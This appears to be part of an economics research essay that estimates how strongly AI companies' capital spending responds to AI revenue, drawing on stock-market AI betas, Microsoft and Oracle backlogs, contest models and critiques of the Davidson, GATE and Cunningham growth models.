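They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, customers' spending and daily users into one index. For each company, they then estimated this equation over 26 weeks ending in September 2025:

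stock return = *a* + β × growth in AI use + *b* × market return + error

The coefficient β is the company's "AI beta". Shares in a company with a high AI beta tended to do better than expected from the market's return in weeks when AI use grew quickly.

Borri and colleagues compared these betas with capex growth at 1,323 US public companies. They measured growth by comparing each company's total capex over three financial quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026 with the same quarters a year earlier. After controlling for industry, company size, recent sales growth and other characteristics, a company with an AI beta one standard deviation higher had capex growth about 9% higher (roughly 5% to 14%, allowing for error). They found no significant link between the betas and research spending.

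A measure based on share prices helped predict later investment, which fits the expected-income hypothesis. By contrast, the earlier study of S&P 500 companies found no significant link between capex and the AI adoption that companies described in their annual reports.

The association between AI beta and later capex is not an estimate of how AI revenue affects capex. The beta contains no information about a company's own AI sales, and one standard deviation of it does not correspond to any percentage change in revenue. Investors may also have bid up some companies' shares because they already knew of plans to expand, in which case those plans would explain both the high beta and the later capex. A better AI model is again a possible common cause.

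The timing is also imperfect, because a quarter that ended in October 2025 began in August, before the period used to measure the AI beta had ended. The five hyperscalers are only a tiny part of the sample, so the 9% figure mostly describes companies that spend far less on AI.

### Signed orders

Backlog, the sales a company has contracted but not yet delivered, is less certain than income already earned but more certain than income the company only hopes for. Microsoft's backlog for business customers rose from $222 billion at the end of 2023 to nearly $300 billion a year later and $625 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the growth came in 2025, after the build-out was well under way.

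Capex tracked backlog closely over the following months. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's backlog rose 99% in the year to March 2026, while its quarterly capex rose 84%. At Oracle, backlog rose 325% in the year to February 2026, to $553 billion, and quarterly capex rose 305%. These figures give an observed elasticity of capex with respect to backlog of 0.89 at Microsoft and 0.97 at Oracle. The elasticity of Microsoft's capex with respect to its AI revenue was 0.76 over the same year.

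Signed orders seem to match the pace of spending better than current sales do, but the evidence is limited to two companies over one year, and Microsoft's backlog includes ordinary software. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a large order can lead a cloud company to build, and a company that has already decided to build can sign larger orders.

In September 2025, Oracle also forecast cloud infrastructure sales of $18 billion for its 2026 financial year, $32 billion for 2027, $73 billion for 2028 and $144 billion for 2030. Its planned capex of $50 billion for 2026 was almost three times that year's expected cloud infrastructure sales, which looks extreme. But it was only about $1.20 for each dollar of sales growth that Oracle expected in 2028, which can look ordinary if the forecast is right.

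A few AI labs account for much of this expected income. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog. Oracle attributed most of a recent quarter's increase in its backlog to large AI contracts. Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with about 2 gigawatts of computing on its Trainium chips and Anthropic with up to 5 gigawatts. Those two agreements could require $70 billion to $105 billion of construction and equipment, at the $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use.

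Customers can't easily cancel most of these orders, since accounting rules generally keep a sale out of backlog if the customer can withdraw without a substantial penalty. A greater danger is that a lab will run short of money and have to renegotiate or default. According to its prospectus, Anthropic had about 2 cents of contracted sales for each dollar it had committed to future computing.

Backlog can make expected income look more certain than it is, because the labs that sign the orders are relying on their own sales forecasts. If several of those forecasts prove too high, orders at Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon could weaken together.

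Oracle takes on less of this risk when customers prepay or bring their own chips. It can still lose future income if such a customer fails, but it has less of its own money tied up in equipment.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

A company may also build because it fears what will happen if it doesn't. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business. A company that reasons this way might build a data centre that it thinks will probably lose money, because losing its position in search or cloud computing would cost more.

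A simple textbook contest shows how rivalry can raise spending without any change in expected revenue. Suppose that AI will produce $100 billion of income after running costs, and that each company wins a share equal to its share of total investment. If *n* identical companies compete for income *R*, each trying to maximise its own profit, their total investment is:

total investment = *R* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

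Two companies would invest a total of $50 billion, and five would invest a total of $80 billion. The industry would earn the same $100 billion either way, so the extra $30 billion only changes who gets it. An outsider who saw investment rise by 60% might wrongly conclude that the companies expected a larger market.

*The AI investment race* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), presents a more detailed contest model of this kind. It models companies competing for a few dominant positions and uses data from their accounts and deals to set the size of the effects. In the model, investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, and about three times that level where demand is less elastic. The BIS also used contest models in its annual report. In those models, the industry's total profit falls as competition drives up capex, and it could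 become negative in bad scenarios, according to Fortune (2026).

These results make capex weaker evidence of expected productivity. If rivalry raised the firms' spending from 2024 to 2027 to 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, Wachter and Wachter's equation gives a 1.9-fold rise in productivity instead of a 2.7-fold rise. If rivalry tripled their spending, the implied rise is 1.2-fold. This adjustment is rough because the BIS model compares investment with the level that is best for society, which can differ from the level the industry's expected income would justify.

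Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the problem and repeat their calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity is 2.0-fold at Amazon, 2.5-fold at Meta, 3.1-fold at Alphabet, 3.6-fold at Microsoft and 6.1-fold at Oracle. Each company therefore needed to expect a large gain, but those expectations can't all come true if the companies are counting on the same customers. For example, two companies that each expect to win 60% of a $100 billion market will together build enough capacity for $120 billion of sales.

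Other motives could have held spending down. A company with a dominant position may limit capacity to keep prices high, and cautious managers may turn down projects that look profitable. Wachter and Wachter note that either would make the true expected gain larger than their estimate. But from 2023 to 2025, cloud companies kept saying they were short of capacity and kept raising their budgets, which looks more like competition to expand than an attempt to restrict supply.

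Rivalry affects how much companies spend more clearly than it affects how strongly their spending responds to revenue. In the simple contest, five companies together invest 80% of the income they expect the market to produce, so a 1% rise in expected income still raises their investment by 1%. High capex is therefore weak evidence that companies expected high industry revenue, but they could still have responded strongly to news that the market was growing.

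## What feedback strength a model can use

A model of AI growth needs a rule for how investment depends on revenue, and the choice of rule largely determines the feedback strength before any data are used. If companies in the model always invest the same share of revenue, a 1% rise in revenue raises investment by 1%. If they invest on forecasts alone, a rise in revenue has no effect unless it changes the forecast. None of the usual rules alone fits the data from 2023 to 2025.

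### Three investment rules

Under the fixed-share rule, companies invest a constant share *s* of AI revenue *R*:

*I* = *s* × *R*

In logarithms, ln *I* = ln *s* + ln *R*, so the feedback strength is one whatever the value of *s*. This rule fits the record badly, because the ratio of hyperscaler capex to lab revenue fell from 71 to 13 in two years. Using total cash flow instead of AI revenue doesn't help much, because capex took a growing share of cash flow. The rule fits better with narrower measures, such as OpenAI's computing costs, or hyperscalers' AI capex in 2025 if their ordinary spending was growing.

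The gradual-adjustment rule allows for the time it takes to plan and build. Revenue sets a target for investment, *T*, and each year companies close a fraction λ of the gap between the target and last year's spending:

ln *I*ₜ − ln *I*ₜ₋₁ = λ × (ln *T*ₜ − ln *I*ₜ₋₁), where ln *T*ₜ = *c* + θ ln *R*ₜ

The feedback strength is λθ in the first year and θ in the long run. If θ is 1 and λ is 0.35, doubling revenue raises investment by 27% after one year, 49% after two and 85% after five. Investment could therefore respond strongly to revenue over several years even if the observed elasticity is low.

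This would explain why the hyperscalers raised their 2026 guidance so little while the labs' revenue more than tripled, but it does not explain the earlier years well. If capex was at its target in 2023 and θ is 1, a λ of 0.36 matches the 51% rise in 2024. The rule then predicts capex of about $510 billion in 2025, because companies would still have been catching up with 2024's revenue growth. Actual capex was $381 billion. If θ can also vary, the best fit has θ at about one third and λ slightly above 1, which means no delay. That is hard to believe, given how long data centres take to build. Two parameters can also fit any two growth rates, so the good fit is not evidence for the rule.

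Under the forward-looking rule, a company compares the cost of equipment with the value of what it will earn. Let *m*ₛ be the income from one more dollar of equipment *s* years from now, after running costs and before wear. The value of that equipment today is:

*q* = E[Σ *m*ₛ(1 − δ)^(*s*−1) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*s*]

Here *r* is the required return and δ is depreciation. If *m* is the same every year, *q* is *m* ÷ (*r* + δ). On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, equipment that costs a dollar and earns 40 cents a year is worth a dollar. If managers come to expect 50 cents, it is worth $1.25, and they build faster until hurrying adds 25 cents to the cost. Economists call this extra cost an adjustment cost, and it includes overtime, premium prices for scarce parts, and mistakes.

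Current revenue does not appear in this equation and matters only as evidence about future income. If AI sales come in 10% above forecast, managers who expect the whole surprise to last will raise their forecast of later income by 10%. Those who think half the surprise is temporary will raise their forecast by 5%, and those who see a sign of faster growth will raise it by more than 10%. The feedback strength can therefore change from year to year, depending on how much managers learn from sales.

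The forward-looking rule fits Microsoft's early spending in 2023, its pause in late 2024, and Meta's heavy spending despite few direct AI sales. The strictest version of the rule, in which managers foresee the whole boom, fits less well. Under that version, capex should have jumped early, limited only by adjustment costs, but companies kept revising their plans upwards. Looser versions can fit almost any spending path because nobody observes what managers expected.

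### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model calculates output and research from capital, labour and computing, then uses the results to set the capital, computing and automation available in the next period (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*).

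Investment in this model depends mainly on a "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors notice its potential and spending on computing speeds up. Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on computing would then double about every three years, based on the past growth of chip sales, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. GDP growth adds to spending growth one for one, so a rise in GDP growth from 3% to 7% adds four percentage points to the growth of spending on the largest training runs.

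The feedback strength is therefore 1 with respect to GDP and almost 0 with respect to AI revenue. Customers paid roughly $60 billion for generative AI in 2025, and the world economy was more than $100 trillion, so doubling that revenue would have added less than 0.1% to GDP. Davidson mentioned that reinvested revenue or impressive demonstrations could bring in the money, but did not model either in detail.

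Davidson was right to let spending take off before revenue did, but assumed spending would grow too slowly. Hyperscaler capex doubled about every 18 months from 2023 to 2025, and AI capex grew faster still. The 6% threshold is harder to check because it refers to what AI could do rather than what customers had bought. It corresponds to about $3 trillion of labour a year, far more than AI companies were earning.

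### Forward-looking investment in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* derives investment from a planning problem instead of a guessed growth rate. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and other capital. The planner maximises the present value of people's wellbeing from consumption:

∫ e^(−(β − *g*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) d*t*

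Here *c* is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, *g* is population growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the default version, the planner knows how much computing it takes to automate each share of the economy's tasks. No company has to earn revenue before it invests. AI affects investment by raising output, which gives the planner more to spend, and by creating future gains that the planner can anticipate.

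Adjustment costs hold the planner back. The model starts with computing investment of $200 billion a year, based on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms spent in 2024. The cost of new computing, relative to its normal price, is:

[(1 + *u*)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ*u*)

Here *u* is the adjustment timescale, two years by default, multiplied by the computing added each year as a share of the existing stock. The exponent χ is 4. If the planner adds computing equal to half the existing stock in a year, *u* is 1 and the new computing costs (16 − 1) ÷ 4 = 3.75 times its normal price.

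The two-year timescale has some support, as it is close to the 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production in a sample of 635 chip factories. The exponent is a judgement. Epoch AI used quadratic costs for ordinary capital and assumed that the supply of AI chips was harder to expand.

These costs look much too steep for the period after 2023. Sales of new AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year. For the stock to grow that fast, additions must run at about 122% of the stock a year, including 30% to replace worn-out chips. Under GATE's default settings, the equipment would then cost about 14 times its normal price. Scarcity surely raised chip prices, but hardly by that much, and the price of an H100 fell between 2023 and 2025.

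Steep adjustment costs also restrict computing more than spending. At that rate of expansion, with the existing stock held fixed, a 1% rise in the value of new computing leads the planner to add about 0.5% more computing but spend about 1.3% more, because each unit costs more. A modeller who fits a dollar elasticity to capex and applies it to computing would overstate its growth.

### GATE's prediction and the objections to it

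GATE's investment forecasts were far above actual spending. Epoch AI's launch article for *GATE* in March 2025 reported that the default run immediately put 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, and called this unrealistic. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The five hyperscalers actually spent about $448 billion that year, including leases. They owned about 71% of the world's AI computing, so total investment may have been around $630 billion, about one fortieth of GATE's $25 trillion.

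The forecast is so high because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and in GATE full automation lets AI do all of their work. Reaching it even a few years sooner can justify an enormous investment.

Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons why real companies might invest less than their model does. Assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed initial investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still roughly $16 trillion. They also suggested that investors might fear regulation, taxes or the cost of automating physical work, or might know of flaws in the model. They took the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI.

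The gap is at least as good a reason not to use GATE's planner to predict company spending. The planner counts benefits to everyone, while a company counts only the income it can keep. Raising adjustment costs would not fix this, since they are already higher than chip prices suggest. The problem is more likely the planner's confidence in full automation. Wachter and Wachter calculated from actual capex that only a 2.7-fold rise in AI-sector productivity was required.

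In one of two outside reviews published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model but wrote that its assumptions about adjustment costs were controversial and needed more explanation. He also objected that the model has only a planner and leaves out taxes, subsidies and other distortions that make private investment differ from what is best for society. Such distortions could raise or lower investment. For example, companies in a winner-take-all market may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits.

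Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt said it handled the path from AI earnings to new chip factories better than earlier models, but made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman AI. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median forecast. Accounting for superhuman AI would probably widen the gap between the model's investment and actual investment, because more powerful AI would be worth more to the planner.

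Epoch AI warns in its guide to GATE that the model's numerical predictions are unreliable and sometimes reflect optimisation errors. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how investment can come before income than for setting the amount of investment.

### One-for-one accumulation in Cunningham's model

Cunningham and colleagues assume a one-for-one link from output to computing, which is close to the fixed-share rule. They compare it with the Solow model, a standard growth model in which people save a constant share of income. They leave the economic loops out of their main numerical calculation because they consider them slower, so the assumption does not affect that result.

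It would matter in a calculation that included them. In their full condition, AI progress accelerates without outside help if the strength of the research loop, in which better AI improves AI research, plus the strength of the economic loops exceeds one. If investment instead rises by *e* percent for each 1% rise in output, the condition becomes:

research loop + *e* × economic loops > 1

They estimate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has raised research productivity by 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%, so they put the strength of the research loop at roughly 0.6. The 9% comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, which they think very likely overstated the gain. If the research loop is 0.6, the economic loops need a strength of 0.4 for acceleration to sustain itself when *e* is 1, 0.53 when *e* is 0.75, and 1.14 when *e* is 0.35.

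Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that labs get more of their budgets from investors, based on those investors' expectations, than from current revenue. They suggest that "output" could instead mean a lab's whole budget, including money from investors. One-for-one spending is then easier to defend, because a lab that raises money for computing will spend most of it on computing. But the model then needs an estimate of how much more money a lab can raise when its AI improves, and they list how financing costs respond to AI capabilities among the data they would most like to have.

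### A worked example

Two equations are enough to show how much the feedback strength matters:

investment growth = *a* + *e* × revenue growth

revenue growth = *b* + *h* × computing growth

Here *a* is investment growth with causes other than AI revenue, such as investors' optimism, and *b* is revenue growth with causes other than computing, such as customers learning to use AI. The feedback strength is *e*, and *h* is the percentage rise in revenue caused by 1% more computing. If growth is steady and computing grows as fast as investment, then:

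investment growth = (*a* + *e* × *b*) ÷ (1 − *e* × *h*)

The loop multiplies outside impulses by 1 ÷ (1 − *eh*). Suppose that *h* is 1, *e* is 0.35, and a wave of optimism adds 10 percentage points to investment growth. Computing and revenue then grow 10 points faster, which adds 3.5 points to investment growth. Those 3.5 points add another 1.2, and so on, for a total of 15.4 points and a multiplier of about 1.5. With *e* at 0.75, the same optimism adds 10, 7.5, 5.6 and so on, for a total of 40 points and a multiplier of 4.

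An error in *e* matters more when *e* is high. Raising *e* from 0.35 to 0.45 increases the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.8, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 increases the multiplier from 4 to 6.7. If *e* × *h* reaches 1, there is no steady growth rate and growth keeps accelerating.

The value of *h* matters just as much. With *e* at 0.75, lowering *h* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the multiplier from 4 to 1.6. OpenAI's revenue rose 13-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its data-centre capacity rose about 9.5-fold, so revenue grew by about 1.1% for each 1% rise in capacity. The 1.1% figure uses capacity in gigawatts, which understates the growth in computing because newer chips do more with the same power. It is not a causal estimate, but it makes an *h* near 1 look reasonable.

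Better chips also make computing grow faster than spending. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a modeller can treat the improvement as another outside impulse by adding *h* × ln 1.49 to *b*. When *h* is 1, this adds about 40 points.

### Why observed elasticities are not feedback strengths

It is tempting to put the observed elasticity of 0.35 straight into the model as *e*. But the same two equations show that the observed elasticity would be:

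investment growth ÷ revenue growth = (*a* + *e* × *b*) ÷ (*b* + *h* × *a*)

If all growth starts with revenue, *a* is zero and the observed elasticity equals *e*. If all growth starts with investors' expectations, *b* is zero and the observed elasticity is 1 ÷ *h*, whatever the value of *e*. In that second case, if *h* is 1, investment and revenue grow at the same rate even if revenue has no effect on investment.

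Data on growth rates alone can't separate the two cases. From 2023 to 2025, total hyperscaler capex grew at a logarithmic rate of about 47% a year and lab revenue at about 133%. Every row below fits those two numbers exactly:

| Investment growth from other causes (*a*) | Feedback strength (*e*) | Multiplier if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 points a year | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 20 points a year | 0.20 | 1.25 |
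| 47 points a year | 0 | 1.0 |

Microsoft's early spending and Meta's willingness to invest without AI customers suggest that *a* was positive, which would put *e* below 0.35. A negative *a* is also possible, because shortages of power and chips kept companies from spending as much as they wanted.

Most of the measurement problems make the observed elasticity too low. Removing spending unrelated to AI raises it to between 0.5 and 1, and delays can hide part of the response. Reverse causation, however, exaggerates the response. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so the feedback strength of AI investment could be higher or lower than 0.35.

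### Choosing a rule in practice

A usable rule can combine the three approaches in one equation:

investment growthₜ = *a*ₜ + *e*ₜ × (*w*₀ × revenue growthₜ + *w*₁ × revenue growthₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ × revenue growthₜ₋₂)

The weights *w* add up to one and spread the response over three years. Setting *a* to zero and both *e* and *w*₀ to one gives the fixed-share rule.

For the hyperscalers' AI investment, a reasonable range for *e* is 0.2 to 0.8, with 0 and 1 as extreme cases. The lower end assumes that expectations added about 20 percentage points a year to capex growth. The upper end is close to the observed elasticity of AI capex in 2025 after subtracting a fixed baseline, and assumes that revenue caused nearly all of that growth. The range is a judgement, not a confidence interval. Values above 1 are also possible, because an early sales surprise can persuade managers that the whole market will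 grow faster. If a model's main conclusion changes within the range, the evidence on capex does not support that conclusion.

A model needs a separate term for expectations, *a*ₜ, that can change when revenue doesn't. Without it, the model can't reproduce Microsoft's pause in late 2024, or a crash that begins when investors lose confidence while sales are still rising. Guidance and signed orders can help set the term for the next year or so. Beyond that, a modeller has to choose scenarios. The loop also amplifies falls in expectations. With *e* at 0.75 and *h* at 1, a 10-point fall in *a* eventually lowers investment growth by 40 points.

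Delays affect short forecasts more than the steady-state multipliers suggest. Suppose that *h* is 1 and that investment responds to the previous year's revenue growth. A lasting 10-point impulse then adds the following to investment growth:

| | *e* = 0.35 | *e* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Year 2 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Year 3 | 14.7 | 23.1 |
| Year 5 | 15.3 | 30.5 |
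| Year 10 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| Eventually | 15.4 | 40.0 |

After two years, the gap between a weak and a strong link is only four points. A poor estimate of *e* is therefore acceptable in a two-year forecast but not in a ten-year one. For the same reason, even perfect data from three years would be little help in estimating the long-run feedback strength.

The link should also tighten when companies need outside money. While the hyperscalers could pay for data centres from advertising and software profits, weak AI sales did not have to stop them. Lenders and new shareholders are more likely to ask for evidence that AI is earning money. If a share *f* of investment comes from outside, one simple version is:

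*e* = (1 − *f*) × *e*(own money) + *f* × *e*(outside money)

Suppose that the feedback strength is 0.3 for a company's own money and 1 for outside money. Both values are guesses. According to company accounts, the increase in hyperscalers' debt equalled 9% of capex in their 2024 financial year and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Using these shares as *f* raises *e* from 0.36 to 0.52 and the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.1.

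Outside money can also weaken the link between revenue and investment for a time, as it did when lenders financed Anthropic's chips and data centres before these earned anything. The link may therefore strengthen only when lenders become nervous, making investment respond more strongly to disappointing revenue than to good revenue. No such episode has occurred since ChatGPT's launch to test this.

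A model should treat labs and hyperscalers separately because labs depend far more on outside money. It then has to avoid counting the same customer dollar at both the lab and the hyperscaler.

The data rule out some settings. A model that starts in 2023 should reproduce a 2.5-fold rise in hyperscaler capex alongside a 14-fold rise in lab revenue, and a doubling of capex as a share of operating cash flow. It should also produce only a small rise in 2026 spending plans while lab revenue more than triples within the year. Setting capex at a fixed share of AI revenue fails the first test, and GATE's default planner invests tens of times too much. Company records also limit how long the delays can be and what share of the money can come from outside.

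They do not show how much of the growth belongs in *a* and how much in *e*, what the hyperscalers would have spent without AI, or how investors would react to a long period of weak sales. A modeller has to choose those values and should show results for several choices. One run should set *e* to zero, because the difference between it and the others is the part of the forecast that depends on AI revenue driving investment.
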